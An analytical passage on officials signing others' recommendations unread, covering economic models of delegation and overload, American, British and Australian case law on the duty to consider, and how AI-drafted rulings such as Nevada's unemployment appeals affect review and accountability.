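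Whether a claim is valid depends on two facts, *x* and *y*, each represented by a number between 0 and 1. The agent and the principal both see *x*, such as the text of a contract, but only the agent sees *y*, such as how a witness behaved while testifying. The principal thinks a claim is valid if *x* + *y* is more than 1. The agent is a "zealot" who wants to uphold more claims, including any for which *x* + *y* is more than a lower threshold, *b*.

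Suppose *b* is 0.8 and the contract is ambiguous, with *x* at 0.5. The agent will uphold the claim if *y* is above 0.3, although the principal would want it above 0.5. The principal knows that some of the claims the agent upholds are bad, but she can't tell which, and reversing them all would throw out more good ones. In the model a bigger mistake also does more harm, and reversing would do about six times as much expected harm as affirming. She therefore affirms everything. With *b* at 0.8, she does so whenever *x* is above 0.2, so the agent decides those cases as he likes.

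When *x* is lower, the contract counts strongly against the claim, and a decision to uphold it makes the principal suspicious. At *x* = 0.1, the agent would like to uphold claims with *y* above 0.7, but the principal wants the threshold to be 0.9. She reverses some of his decisions to uphold, without a fixed pattern that he could exploit. Reversals hurt the agent's reputation, so he compromises and upholds claims only when *y* is above 0.8.

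The more the agent minds being reversed, the less often the principal has to reverse him. Under the paper's formula, she has to reverse half of the flagged decisions if his dislike of a reversal is 0.1 on the scale that measures the harm from mistakes, but only a tenth if it is 0.9. He compromises by the same amount in both cases. Two reviewers could therefore have very different override rates on these decisions and exert the same control, which is another reason not to judge a reviewer by her override rate.

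Baker and Kornhauser also argue that a principal is better off with an overconfident agent than a timid one, if both disagree with her equally often. An overconfident agent relies too much on what only he can see, and a timid one relies too little on it. The timid agent's decisions therefore mostly reflect what the principal already knows, while the overconfident agent's give her information she couldn't get otherwise. She can also threaten to reverse him when the facts she can see clearly favour a different decision. An official choosing whose work to sign unread could similarly defer more readily to a caseworker who has met the family than to one who has only summarised the file.

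The model provides less support for a reviewer who never looks at anything. The principal affirms a whole class of decisions, but she checks *x* every time to see whether the case is in that class. If she stopped, there would be no red flags and the agent would have no reason to compromise. Checking one fact on the front page takes much less work than reading the file, and many people would still call it rubber-stamping.

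### Why an overloaded superior may get more effort

Samaha treats overload as a constraint that officials have to put up with, but economists have found a possible advantage in it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority from "real authority", which is close to what Samaha calls actual power. In their theory, real authority depends on who has the information. A subordinate with more real authority shows more initiative, but his superior loses some control. They say overload increases a subordinate's real authority, as do urgency, lenient rules and having several superiors.

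An example with invented payoffs shows how the trade-off can work. A superior and her subordinate are each looking for a new project. She finds her favourite, worth $1,000 to her, with probability *E*. If she finds nothing, she approves whatever he proposes, and his favourite is worth $800 to her. If neither finds anything, there is no project.

The subordinate gains $100 if his own project goes ahead. He finds one with probability *e*, and the effort costs him 50*e*² dollars, so each increase in his chance of success costs more than the last. His work only makes a difference when she has found nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. The part of his payoff that depends on his effort is therefore

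100(1 − *E*)*e* − 50*e*²

This is largest when *e* = 1 − *E*. If she looks hard and has a 60 percent chance of finding her own project, he works until he has a 40 percent chance of finding his. If she is busy and has only a 20 percent chance, he works until he has an 80 percent chance. He does more when she is busy because his work is less likely to be wasted.

Before subtracting the cost of her own time, the superior's expected payoff is

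1,000*E* + 800(1 − *E*)*e*

This comes to $728 when she looks hard and $712 when she is busy. Being busy cuts her own chance of finding a project by two-thirds, but she loses only $16 because her subordinate makes up nearly all the difference. She is better off busy if the time she saves is worth more than that.

She could try to get the same result by promising not to interfere, but he would find the promise hard to believe. Her own favourite is worth $200 more to her than his, so she will be tempted to look for it if she has a free afternoon. A heavy workload makes the promise credible because it leaves her no time to look. In the models of Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, the boss had to protect a reputation for ratifying her subordinate's choices. An overloaded boss doesn't need that reputation, as long as the subordinate can see how busy she is.

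The result depends on how closely their interests match. If his project is worth only $300 to her instead of $800, she gets $648 when she looks hard and $392 when she is busy. He still works harder when she is busy, but on projects she doesn't much want. A judge who signs a prosecutor's draft findings has this problem, because extra effort from the prosecutor goes into winning the case.

A recommender who shows more initiative is also not necessarily more accurate. An expert who cares about getting the right answer may work harder if he knows the official will approve it without checking, while a police officer who only needs a signature may put in less effort. An official who cites overload to defend approving without review therefore needs to know what her recommender is trying to achieve.

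### Whether open delegation would be better

If the official isn't going to review the recommendation, she could just give the recommender the power to decide. Walters takes this objection seriously and doubts that rubber stamps compare well with the alternatives in most situations. Delegated judgment and independent judgment each need only one person, while a rubber stamp needs two. The second person is unlikely to improve the decision much if she signs by rote, and the extra step takes more work if she does some reviewing.

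Delegation is more honest too, because a rejected applicant knows whom to blame.

The cost objection is the less serious of the two. A signature takes a few seconds, and in the worked example even a $25 review can be worth much more than it costs. Walters's point does hold for a policy where the official signs everything without reading it. Such a policy needs some justification other than better decisions.

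A minister can't be blamed for failing to delegate a decision if the law forbids delegating it. But this excuses only the minister and doesn't justify the practice of signing unread. If officials routinely sign a certain kind of decision unread and the results are fine, the legislature should consider letting them delegate it openly. If the results would alarm the legislature, the signatures have been hiding a problem.

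Someone who still has to sign off on a decision also keeps the power to step in. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit note that a person who hands over a decision can control the result in several ways, such as treating the other person as an adviser whose proposals still need approval. They describe how Larry Summers, who led economic policy in Barack Obama's White House, sometimes ended an argument with his team by saying "All right you geniuses, you figure it out." The team then had the actual power to decide, but everyone knew Summers could take it back.

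But a person who delegates openly can usually take the power back too, and Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think that knowing this may be enough to restrain the delegate. A signature adds the chance to stop a particular decision before it takes effect. That chance matters a lot for a deportation or a search, which nobody can fully undo, and much less for a parking permit, which the office can correct the following week after a complaint.

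The power to stop a decision is also useless unless the official has some way of knowing when to use it. She might hear from the applicant, or notice a warning sign on the front page, as the principal does in Baker and Kornhauser's model. This is harder with technical subjects. Expertise is a strong reason to let somebody else decide, but Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit point out that it also makes the expert's judgments hard to oversee, even when they conceal a controversial choice of values. A minister can sign an engineer's flood plan for years without learning that it protects one town by putting another at greater risk of flooding.

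So the objection holds against quite a lot of rubber-stamping. Where the law allows delegation and mistakes are easy to reverse, an office gains little from having an official sign recommendations without reviewing them. The case for keeping the signature is much stronger when the decision is hard to undo and the official has an easy and reliable way to learn which files to stop.

### Hidden responsibility

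People who accuse an official of rubber-stamping often suspect that somebody is dodging responsibility. Samaha argues that such complaints often distract from other explanations for the practice and from "deeper concerns about power and results". Walters says more bluntly that complaints about transparency often mask simple disagreement with the decision.

Some complaints about rubber-stamping are surely objections to the result rather than the procedure. A scholar who lost a grant because an official adopted a chatbot's label might never have objected when an official approved that grant on a panel's recommendation without reading the application. One way to test such a complaint is to ask whether the person would still make it if the same procedure had produced a result they liked, and many people wouldn't.

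But a complaint can be correct even if it serves the person making it. Larrea's lawyer wanted him to win his immigration appeal, but not knowing whether anyone had read the file also made it harder to show a court what had gone wrong. Walters accepts that such uncertainty is a disadvantage for observers. That uncertainty would count against rubber-stamping even if the decision turned out to be right.

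Walters's account of the Department of Government Efficiency is a harder case for Samaha. Critics argued that Elon Musk's appointment to lead the department was unconstitutional. Their argument failed, Walters says, partly because the department had no formal authority to end federal programmes and needed another body to approve its decisions. This split between power and authority made it harder to challenge the person who seemed to be making the decisions. Samaha should take that complaint seriously on his own terms, because it is about power.

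People can also have respectable reasons for shifting responsibility to someone else. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit cite the sixteenth-century political thinker Jean Bodin, who argued that independent judges are useful to a king because he can attribute necessary but unpopular decisions to them. People defend independent central banks on similar grounds. A president may be reluctant to keep money tight while unemployment is high, so it helps if someone else makes that decision.

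These examples support open delegation more than rubber-stamping. The king can point to the judges because everyone knows the judges decided, and the public knows to blame the central bank for interest rates. When an official rubber-stamps a decision, it carries her name although her staff made it. She can say that she relied on them, and they can say that they only made a recommendation.

An office can remove much of the problem of hidden responsibility by announcing how it makes decisions. It could say that staff decide all claims under $2,000, that an official signs them without reading them, and that anyone who objects can ask for a proper review. Applicants would then know whose judgment they had received. The Justice Department did something like this when it published its streamlining rule for immigration appeals in 1999. A lawsuit alleged that it later extended the procedure to more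 appeals through internal memoranda. If so, the people affected had grounds to complain that the department hid who was responsible for their decisions, whether or not they deserved to win.

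## What the law asks of an official who signs another person's work

An office that tells people its officials sign without reading still needs the law to allow it. Samaha thinks it usually does. In the abstract that Notice & Comment reprinted, he describes the law on rubber-stamping as "largely permissive yet not well-settled". Where the law disfavours the practice, he thinks it requires only a little thought from the official, and that this requirement probably can't be enforced. The American cases mostly support him, but Australian courts have enforced a stricter duty. British courts have avoided much of the problem by letting officials decide in a minister's name.

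### The Kansas City stockyards

The leading American cases arose from a dispute over fees for selling livestock. In June 1933 Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, signed an order cutting the maximum fees that market agencies could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. Under the statute, he could set rates only after a "full hearing". The agencies brought fifty suits, alleging that Wallace had signed without hearing or reading any of the evidence, the oral arguments or their briefs, and that he knew only what his staff had told him.

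In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an order by the Secretary of Agriculture was void if the market agencies challenging it could prove that he had not considered the evidence. "The one who decides must hear," Chief Justice Hughes wrote. An examiner could still take the evidence and subordinates could sift it, but the official who made the findings had to consider the evidence behind them. Courts treated the Secretary's findings of fact as conclusive, and Hughes thought this made sense only if the Secretary had based them on the evidence.

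An Acting Secretary had heard the oral argument. Hughes explained that if the Acting Secretary had also made the findings and the order, the case would have raised only a question of delegation. Instead, a different official, who hadn't heard the argument, took responsibility for the order.

Hughes also refused to accept the order's own wording as proof. Wallace had signed a statement that the order followed "careful consideration of the entire record". If that statement were enough, an official could meet any requirement by claiming to have met it. The Court sent the case back so that the agencies could try to prove their allegations.

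The duty was narrow from the start. It came from a statute that required a full hearing, and Hughes distinguished this kind of decision, which resembles a judge's, from ordinary executive business. The duty wouldn't stop a minister from signing routine fishing licences without reading them.

Back in the trial court, Wallace testified about how he had decided. The record contained about 10,000 pages of testimony and more than 1,000 pages of statistics, and he had "dipped into it from time to time to get its drift". He read the agencies' briefs and the transcript of the oral argument at home. He also met several times with officials from the department's Bureau of Animal Industry, which had drafted 180 findings for him. He signed the findings after changing a few of the rates. He testified that the order represented his "own independent reactions" to the Bureau's findings.

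Wallace gave the matter some serious thought, so he wasn't clearly rubber-stamping, but he depended on the Bureau for most of what he knew about the evidence. When the case returned in 1938, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide whether he had read enough. It held that courts shouldn't probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required, and it assumed he had understood the evidence well enough.

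The agencies still won, because they didn't see the Bureau's findings until after Wallace had signed the order. The Bureau had acted as prosecutor in the case and then discussed its proposals with him privately. Hughes compared this to a trial judge who lets one side's lawyer write the findings and adopts them before the other side can object.

The right to see the proposed findings is easier to enforce than the duty to hear, because the agencies could show that nobody had sent them the draft without knowing what Wallace was thinking. But the Bureau could have satisfied that right by sending the agencies a copy and inviting objections, and Wallace could still have signed the same findings after reading no more than he did.

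Wallace reopened the case to settle who should get more than half a million dollars in disputed fees. In 1939 he set the same rates again for the disputed period. The agencies questioned him at trial about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), and Justice Frankfurter wrote that Wallace "should never have been subjected to this examination". He reasoned that questioning a judge this way would destroy judicial responsibility, and that an official doing similar work deserved the same independence.

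Justice Roberts dissented, pointing out that the agencies' costs had risen since 1933, yet the new findings repeated the old cost figures to the fourth decimal place, with one immaterial exception. The repeated figures look a lot like the prosecutors' headings that judges left on their own orders. The majority answered that Wallace had noted the changes and drawn a different conclusion from them.

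### Why the duty became so hard to enforce

The Supreme Court kept the duty to hear but removed the most direct way to prove a breach. The agencies knew how Wallace had handled the record only because he had answered written questions and testified. After 1941, a challenger normally can't question the official about this and needs other evidence, such as a public admission or a log showing that the official signed a minute after the file arrived.

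Restricting these questions makes sense because a cabinet secretary who signs thousands of documents couldn't do the job if every disappointed party could question him about each one. The answers might also be unreliable, as the Utah judges' surprise at their own review times suggests.

American courts also start from a presumption of regularity, which Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*, describes as the assumption that the government follows the rules and tells the truth. The presumption covers an agency's process and factual statements, but not whether its decision was reasonable or lawful. It also allows the decision-maker to rely on staff to manage a large record. To overcome it, a challenger needs clear evidence of irregularity, which Kranz says challengers have rarely been able to produce.

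A challenger therefore needs evidence of irregularity before the court will order the agency to hand over more evidence, and may be unable to get it. Kranz lists some evidence that might suffice, including official statements that contradict the agency's explanation, documents obtained under freedom of information law, resignations in protest, and decisions made unusually fast. Unusual speed is the most useful sign of rubber-stamping, but it may not be enough. Albathani lost his case despite evidence of how fast the immigration board worked.

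American courts pay more attention to the reasons an agency gives, an emphasis on explanation that Pasquale contrasts with the Australian emphasis on consideration. An agency must give a satisfactory explanation connecting the facts it found to its choice. But staff can write that explanation, and an official can sign it without reading it. Good reasons are therefore evidence that somebody thought about the case, though not necessarily the official who signed.

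### When a judge signs a warrant unread

In *United States v. Leon* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use evidence from a search under a defective warrant if the police had reasonably relied on it. The Court made an exception for cases in which the magistrate who issued the warrant had "wholly abandoned his judicial role". It cited *Lo-Ji Sales v. New York* (1979), in which a town justice joined a police search of an adult bookshop and decided on the spot what to seize.

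Lower courts have had to decide whether much less dramatic conduct also counts. *United States v. Waln*, a 2017 South Dakota decision that the defence lawyer John Wesley Hall reprinted in part, compares several examples.

| Case | What the judge did | Abandoned the judicial role? |
|---|---|---|
| *Decker* (1992) | Signed without reading the warrant or the affidavit, among other problems | Yes |
| *Tagbering* (1993) | Looked through the affidavit for five minutes | No |
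| *Hallam* (2005) | Asked no questions and was anxious to get back to bed | No |
| *Waln* (2017) | Had the officer read the affidavit aloud and asked no questions | No |

The court in *Waln* thought the judge should have been more demanding, but it did not consider him a rubber stamp. It also quoted an appeals court's view that a judge does not abandon the judicial role just by wrongly finding probable cause. In these cases, judges could pass the test by reading or listening to the affidavit, even if they asked no questions and made a mistake.

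The case of the Utah judge who approved a 2,700-word affidavit in 46 seconds falls somewhere between *Decker* and *Tagbering*, because the judge might have read the few paragraphs that mattered. A defendant can at least get some evidence from the court log without having to question the judge.

Samaha's description fits this rule well. The rule requires very little of a judge, and defendants often can't show that a judge did even less.

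### Officials who decide in a minister's name

British courts took a different approach to overloaded ministers. In *Local Government Board v. Arlidge* (1915), the House of Lords upheld a board's rejection of a property owner's appeal, although the board hadn't told him which official decided it. The American government relied on this case in the 1936 *Morgan* litigation, but Hughes didn't follow it because he said it concerned a different kind of administrative action.

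The leading British case is *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943). The government had requisitioned a food factory under wartime emergency regulations that gave the power to the Commissioners of Works. A civil servant signed the notice, and the owners objected that the Commissioners had never considered the matter themselves. Lord Greene, in the Court of Appeal, rejected the argument. He reasoned that ministers had far too many functions to attend to each one personally, so a responsible official's decision was, constitutionally, the minister's own. Parliament could hold the minister to account for it, including for giving the work to someone too junior.

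Under the *Carltona* principle, an official can study the file, decide and sign, so the papers don't have to go to a minister who won't read them. This is very close to delegated judgment, except that the decision legally remains the minister's. It avoids an empty signature, but accountability to Parliament may do little for a factory owner affected by the decision, since a minister responsible for thousands of decisions is unlikely to suffer much over one of them.

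The principle has limits. Gerry Adams, who later led the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, was convicted of trying to escape from internment in the 1970s. A junior minister had signed the order detaining him, which the legislation allowed. But in *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State had to decide personally whether to make the order. He hadn't considered Adams's case, so the detention was unlawful and the Court quashed the convictions.

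The government's lawyers had spotted the problem in 1974, but Adams discovered it decades later, through government papers that had become public. A personal duty to decide is enforceable if the evidence emerges, but that can take decades.

### Ministers who must read for themselves

*Tickner v Chapman* (1995) arose from a plan to build a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia. A group of Aboriginal women objected that the area was sacred to them, for reasons they couldn't disclose publicly. Some of their evidence reached the minister, Robert Tickner, in envelopes marked for women only. A woman on his staff read it, and he relied on a summary. He banned the bridge, and the developers challenged the ban in court.

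The statute required the minister, Tickner, to "consider" the representations people had made to him. As Pasquale recounts, Justice Burchett accepted that a minister could have help finding out what the documents contained, but held that he had to assess their worth himself. For Justice Kiefel, a summary alone wasn't enough, because the minister would be considering "someone else's view of them". The court refused to restore the ban.

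Tickner had a respectable reason for not reading the papers, but the duty applies to a minister who is trying to be considerate as much as to a careless one. The women who had asked for the restriction lost the protection he had given them, partly because he respected their request.

In some ways, this duty isn't much stricter than the one in the 1936 *Morgan* decision. Wallace read the agencies' briefs himself, so he might have satisfied Kiefel even though he read only parts of the rest of the record. The duties differ more in what courts will accept as proof.

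In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the minister had personally cancelled two men's visas after spending at most 43 minutes on the two cases. The submissions ran to more than 700 pages, which left him less than four seconds a page. The timing was enough for the Federal Court to infer, without anyone having to cross-examine him, that he couldn't have given the cases the thought the law required, and it set both decisions aside.

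Samaha's claim that a demand for thought is probably unenforceable is therefore too strong for Australia. Courts there can enforce it when they have a record of the time spent and are willing to draw conclusions from it. But the person affected may still gain very little, because a minister who loses for spending only 43 minutes on two cases can spend longer on them and make the same decisions again. Australia's High Court has also warned judges, in *Plaintiff M1/2021 v Minister for Home Affairs* (2022), not to use the idea of an "active intellectual process" to review whether a decision was right.

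Pasquale thinks requiring a minister to read all 700 pages would be excessive, but he would require the minister to consider carefully the core arguments and any supporting points that could decide the case. If there are too many cases for that, he suggests appointing more ministers or letting Parliament authorize more people to decide. Delegating openly is better than asking an overworked minister to pretend to have considered each case.

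### Ratification and the duty to supervise

An American official can also approve a decision after somebody else has acted on it. After *Lucia v. SEC*, Securities and Exchange Commission officials ratified the past decisions of the agency's improperly appointed in-house judges. Walters writes in Jotwell that the Supreme Court tacitly approved of rubber-stamping by ignoring it.

The Court's silence is weak support for that reading. In *Lucia*, the Court expressly left open whether an order ratifying the judges' earlier appointments was valid. It also gave Raymond Lucia a new hearing before a different official, a much better remedy than a new signature on the old decision.

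The Federal Election Commission started a case against Legi-Tech while the commission's membership was unconstitutional, then changed its membership and voted to ratify what it had done. Legi-Tech complained that the vote was a rubber stamp. In *FEC v. Legi-Tech* (1996), a federal appeals court accepted the ratification at face value and declined to examine the commissioners' deliberations. An official who ratifies a decision therefore gets much the same protection from questioning as an official who makes one.

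*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) seems to cast more doubt on the legality of rubber-stamping. Administrative patent judges could cancel a patent, and no superior in the executive branch could review their decision. The Supreme Court found this unconstitutional and held that the President could not delegate "the obligation to supervise". Walters suggests that this obligation may be hard to reconcile with rubber-stamping agency decisions.

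The remedy in *Arthrex* makes the conflict less serious than it sounds. The Court gave the director of the patent office the power to review the judges' decisions but said the director didn't have to review every one. A director who let nearly all of them stand unread would still have that power. The duty to supervise seems to require that someone be able to step in, not that they read the file.

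The Court's more recent decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* also strengthens control from above. According to Jotwell's *The Unitary Executive at the Border (and Beyond)*, the Court overruled the precedent that had upheld legal limits on the President's power to remove the leaders of independent agencies. The threat of removal may make those leaders more careful to do what the President wants, but nobody can tell from it whether they read what they sign.

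### Finding out who decided

In cases about the Department of Government Efficiency, American courts have faced the more basic question of who made the decisions. Elon Musk boasted in February 2025 that "we" had spent the weekend feeding USAID, the American foreign aid agency, "into the wood chipper". After people sued, he maintained that others had made the official decisions. The plaintiffs in *Does v. Musk* wanted to question him and two officials who had worked at the agency, Peter Marocco and Jeremy Lewin.

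The government objected under the "apex doctrine", which protects senior officials from having to give depositions (sworn testimony before trial) except in extraordinary circumstances. According to Bernard Bell's *Deposing the Sorcerer's Apprentice* (Notice & Comment, 2026), Judge Chuang allowed the depositions in February 2026, partly because he doubted that the three men had been senior enough for the protection. The plaintiffs had also promised not to ask why the decisions were made, and wanted to know only who had made them and when.

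Chuang had already ordered the government to produce documents showing who authorised the main steps in closing the agency, and it hadn't supplied any. He inferred that the key orders had been oral, so there was no other way to find out who had authorised the steps.

This distinction between who decided and why is useful when the person with formal authority heard about a decision only after staff had carried it out. A court can establish that without asking what anyone was thinking. The distinction is less useful when the right official signed in time but didn't read the document. A dated memo with the right signature might have protected the government from these depositions, even if the signer had given it no thought. Bell argues that courts should protect officials from testifying only if their agencies have proper routines for deliberating and recording decisions. That would encourage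 agencies to keep better records, though officials would still sign some of them without thought.

Courts have also become less willing to trust what the government tells them. In September 2025, Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) counted more than 35 cases in which courts had distrusted the government's information or statements. The count passed 60 by November, and Just Security had found 90 cases by March 2026. According to Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”*, judges across the ideological spectrum have concluded that the presumption of regularity no longer holds for the Trump administration's practices. Just Security links the Supreme Court's own change of position to *Trump v. Cook*.

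Most of this distrust concerns whether the government is telling the truth, not whether an official read a file. But a court that no longer trusts an agency's account may be more willing to let a challenger see the agency's records, which may show that nobody with authority considered the decision. The law could become less permissive in this way without imposing any new duty on officials to consider what they sign.

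Disputes over the autopen are also about who made the decision. Presidents have used the machine for decades, including for urgent documents while they are travelling. Bloomberg Government's *The Autopen* (2025) explains the worry that anyone with access to it could exercise presidential power without a clear written record. In March 2025, Donald Trump declared that pardons Joe Biden had issued by autopen were void.

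The use of a machine is weak support for that claim. In 2005, the Justice Department advised that a president who has decided to sign a bill may direct someone else to put his signature on it, including by autopen. A pardon may not need a signature at all. Volokh (2025) pointed to a 2024 appeals court decision that a pardon doesn't even have to be written.

It matters much more whether Biden decided to grant the pardons. He said in July 2025 that he had made every clemency decision himself. For some large groups, though, he had approved the criteria and his staff had listed the people who met them. Jimmy Carter's 1977 pardon for Vietnam draft evaders also covered a category of people, but Carter put the category in the pardon itself. If Biden's staff made a mistake in applying his criteria, they could have given clemency to someone he never meant to include. A challenger would struggle to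 prove such a mistake without questioning Biden or his aides, and courts would be at least as reluctant to make a president explain his decisions as they were to make a Secretary of Agriculture explain his.

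## How automated recommendations change incentives and accountability

Joe Biden's aides could explain how they chose the names on his clemency lists, if a court were willing to ask. A program that drafts decisions can't explain its work in the same way, and nobody can discipline it for a bad draft. Software also changes how many drafts an official receives and how hard it is to reject one.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

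In Nevada, someone who disagrees with a decision about unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who holds a hearing and writes a ruling. In September 2023 the state started working with Google on software that would draft the ruling for the referee to check, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The software compares the transcript of the Zoom hearing with earlier cases and with state and federal law. Fordham IPLJ's *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) describes the method as retrieval-augmented generation, which means the software looks up relevant material in the employment department's database and bases its text on what it finds.

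Officials have given several versions of the claim that the software would cut a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

| Year | Ruling without the software | Software's draft | Referee's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 hours on average | Within 5 minutes | No figure |
| 2025 | "Hours" | 2 minutes | 3 to 5 minutes |
| 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

Carl Stanfield, the department's IT administrator, gave the 2024 figures to The Nevada Independent and the 2025 ones to Route Fifty. Route Fifty wrote as if the software were already drafting rulings in real appeals, but in March 2026 The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that disappointing accuracy had delayed the launch, which was still weeks away.

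Windows Central's *Nevada plans to use Google AI to expedite unemployment benefits appeals* quotes a critic as saying, "The time savings they're looking for only happens if the review is very cursory." This is only partly true on the 2026 figures, because five minutes of drafting and half an hour of checking would still save more than two hours on a three-hour ruling. But if a ruling used to take ten minutes, even the shortest check would make the process slower. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, makes a similar point about simple cases in *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent. To save time on those cases, referees would need to check drafts in under five minutes, which is roughly what Stanfield described in 2025.

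An office that has promised savings may also find it hard to allow longer reviews later. Route Fifty reported a state estimate that the software made the process four times faster, which would cut three hours to 45 minutes. If the department relied on that estimate to give each referee four times as many cases, a referee couldn't spend three hours on a difficult one without falling behind. The department's workload now gives it less reason to shorten reviews than it had when the state signed the contract. Driscoll says the department had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals in the summer of 2024, including 1,500 left over from the pandemic, but the pandemic backlog has since subsided.

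The contract required the software to make decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten, although the state wants it to do better. In tests on old appeals, the software sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, told The Nevada Independent that both problems had been fixed, but that teaching the software to rule accurately was taking "a lot longer than we thought".

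At the contractual minimum, 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong. The careful reviewer in the earlier worked example corrected half of the wrong recommendations and spoiled 2 percent of the right ones. If Nevada's referees did the same, 68 rulings would be wrong. If they did the same as the hurried reviewer, who corrected a tenth of the wrong recommendations and spoiled 0.5 percent of the right ones, about 95 would be wrong. Nobody has published the real rates for Nevada's referees, but when recommendations are wrong this often, the time referees spend checking them could matter a great deal.

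A referee's mistake may also be hard to undo. Pasquale quotes an Ars Technica report in which experts warned that a Nevada court can't substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If the software gets the testimony wrong and the referee signs, the claimant may be unable to have the error corrected in court.

The best defence of a short check is that the referee already knows the case. The Nevada Independent's description suggests that the referee who signs the ruling will be the one who held the hearing. She would then have heard the witnesses and could spot a misstatement faster than a stranger. But a referee who writes her own ruling has to explain how the evidence supports the result, and she may discover while writing that it doesn't. Reading a finished draft gives her less reason to work through that explanation herself.

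Driscoll wrote that the department had rolled the software out, but he gave no results from live appeals.

### The work of disagreeing

A judge who dislikes a clerk's draft can tell the clerk to write another one, which takes the judge a short conversation and the clerk an afternoon. When software writes the draft, more of this work may fall on the reviewer. Under Nevada's plan, a referee who rejects a draft has to revise it herself, and the department then investigates.

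Suppose a referee spends 15 minutes reading each draft and finds that one in ten is wrong. For every ten drafts, she spends two and a half hours reading, an hour rewriting the bad one, and half an hour answering the department's questions, or four hours in all. A colleague who reads the drafts for just as long but signs every one finishes an hour and a half earlier, so anyone comparing their output would think he was the better worker.

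Driscoll predicts that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will become "the bottleneck", and will know it. The referee would also be second-guessing a $2.6 million system that her director has publicly supported. Driscoll, a critic of the project, is arguing from incentives and has no evidence of how Nevada treats its referees. But the incentive to approve drafts arises whenever managers count finished cases and disagreement takes longer, even if nobody at the department wants referees to give in.

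It is sensible for the department to investigate when a referee disagrees with the software, since the referee's correction may be the first sign that the software misapplies a statute. But if only disagreement triggers an inquiry, a referee who catches a mistake has to do extra work, while one who misses it hears nothing. The department could reduce this problem by having someone else conduct the inquiry or by giving the referee credit for the time.

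Disagreeing with a human recommender can also be difficult. Utah's judges had to give a reason when they denied a warrant, and a minister who keeps rejecting her staff's advice will find work unpleasant. But staff may also make it easier to disagree. A clerk who was unsure about a case can say so when he hands over the draft, or offer to write one that reaches the opposite conclusion.

### Who gets the blame

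An official who overrides a recommendation and turns out to be wrong has made the mistake alone. If she follows a wrong recommendation, she can say that she relied on a system her employer bought and tested. This difference gives her a reason to follow recommendations she doubts, even if she cares about getting the right answer.

Suppose a reviewer thinks the software's draft has a 60 percent chance of being wrong. To get the right outcome, she should override it. But suppose a mistake she makes alone would hurt her career twice as much as one she shares with the software. If a shared mistake counts as 1 unit of harm, her expected harm is 0.6 if she follows the draft and 0.4 × 2, or 0.8, if she overrides it. Signing the draft is therefore safer for her, even though she believes it is probably wrong.

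More generally, let *p* be the chance that the draft is wrong and *k* the number of times worse it is for her to be wrong alone. Overriding is the safer choice only if

*p* > *k*/(1 + *k*)

If *k* is 2, she needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the draft is wrong before she overrides it, and if *k* is 9, more than 90 percent sure. If blame were equal, *k* would be 1 and she would override whenever she thought the draft was more likely wrong than right.

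In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system despite having had only limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, though the design of the automation had contributed to the loss of control.

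An official can both hide behind a system and take the blame for it, because she may answer to different people at different times. This week, her supervisor sees that she has overridden four drafts and fallen behind. If a newspaper discovers a wrongful denial two years later, the agency can point to her signature. Nevada's officials have emphasised that the software doesn't make the final decisions because a person must verify them. This reassures the public, but it also makes the referee responsible for every error in a ruling she signs.

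An official who reviews automated recommendations may reasonably keep approving them when overriding one would almost certainly bring her trouble soon and a scandal over any particular file is unlikely. If a scandal does occur, she may be blamed for the system's failure even though she responded sensibly to the incentives her office gave her.

Elish's idea fits a referee less well than a pilot. A pilot may have seconds to understand what the automation has done, whereas a referee with half an hour and the full record can check a quotation against the transcript. If she doesn't check, she deserves some of the blame. Blaming her would be much less fair if her manager had allowed her only three minutes.

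### Reasons written by a machine

When people wrote an agency's reasons, they were at least evidence that somebody had thought about the case. The Atlanta clerk couldn't have written a plausible opinion without reading at least some of the filings. Generative AI can write a plausible explanation even if nobody in the office has thought about the case.

In 2025, staff of two American federal judges used generative AI to draft orders that, according to a report Pasquale quotes, misquoted state law, referred to people who weren't in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants. Anyone who checked the orders against the filings could have seen that some of the people named weren't in them.

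Like the prosecutors' headings that judges left on their own orders, a fictional person in a ruling is good evidence that nobody checked it properly. But this evidence depends on the software making obvious mistakes. If a better model stops inventing people, its drafts will contain fewer errors, but outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a judge read them. An official could gradually review less even as her rulings appeared to improve.

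Writing in Jotwell about Samaha's article, Walters warns that generative AI brings a "promise (or temptation) to rubber-stamp purely artificial power at scale". An agency that denied 10,000 claims with a page of individual reasoning for each would once have needed a large staff, some of whom might have noticed a problem. It can now produce those pages with very few people, and the tailored explanations look more careful than a form letter.

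Pasquale thinks that in many cases the law should require both reasons and a human who gives them. He starts from the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng's idea that governments must account to people for what they do. He understands an account as a kind of narrative that explains how and why something happened. In his view, a text that merely resembles such a narrative is not enough, because nobody went through the reasoning it describes.

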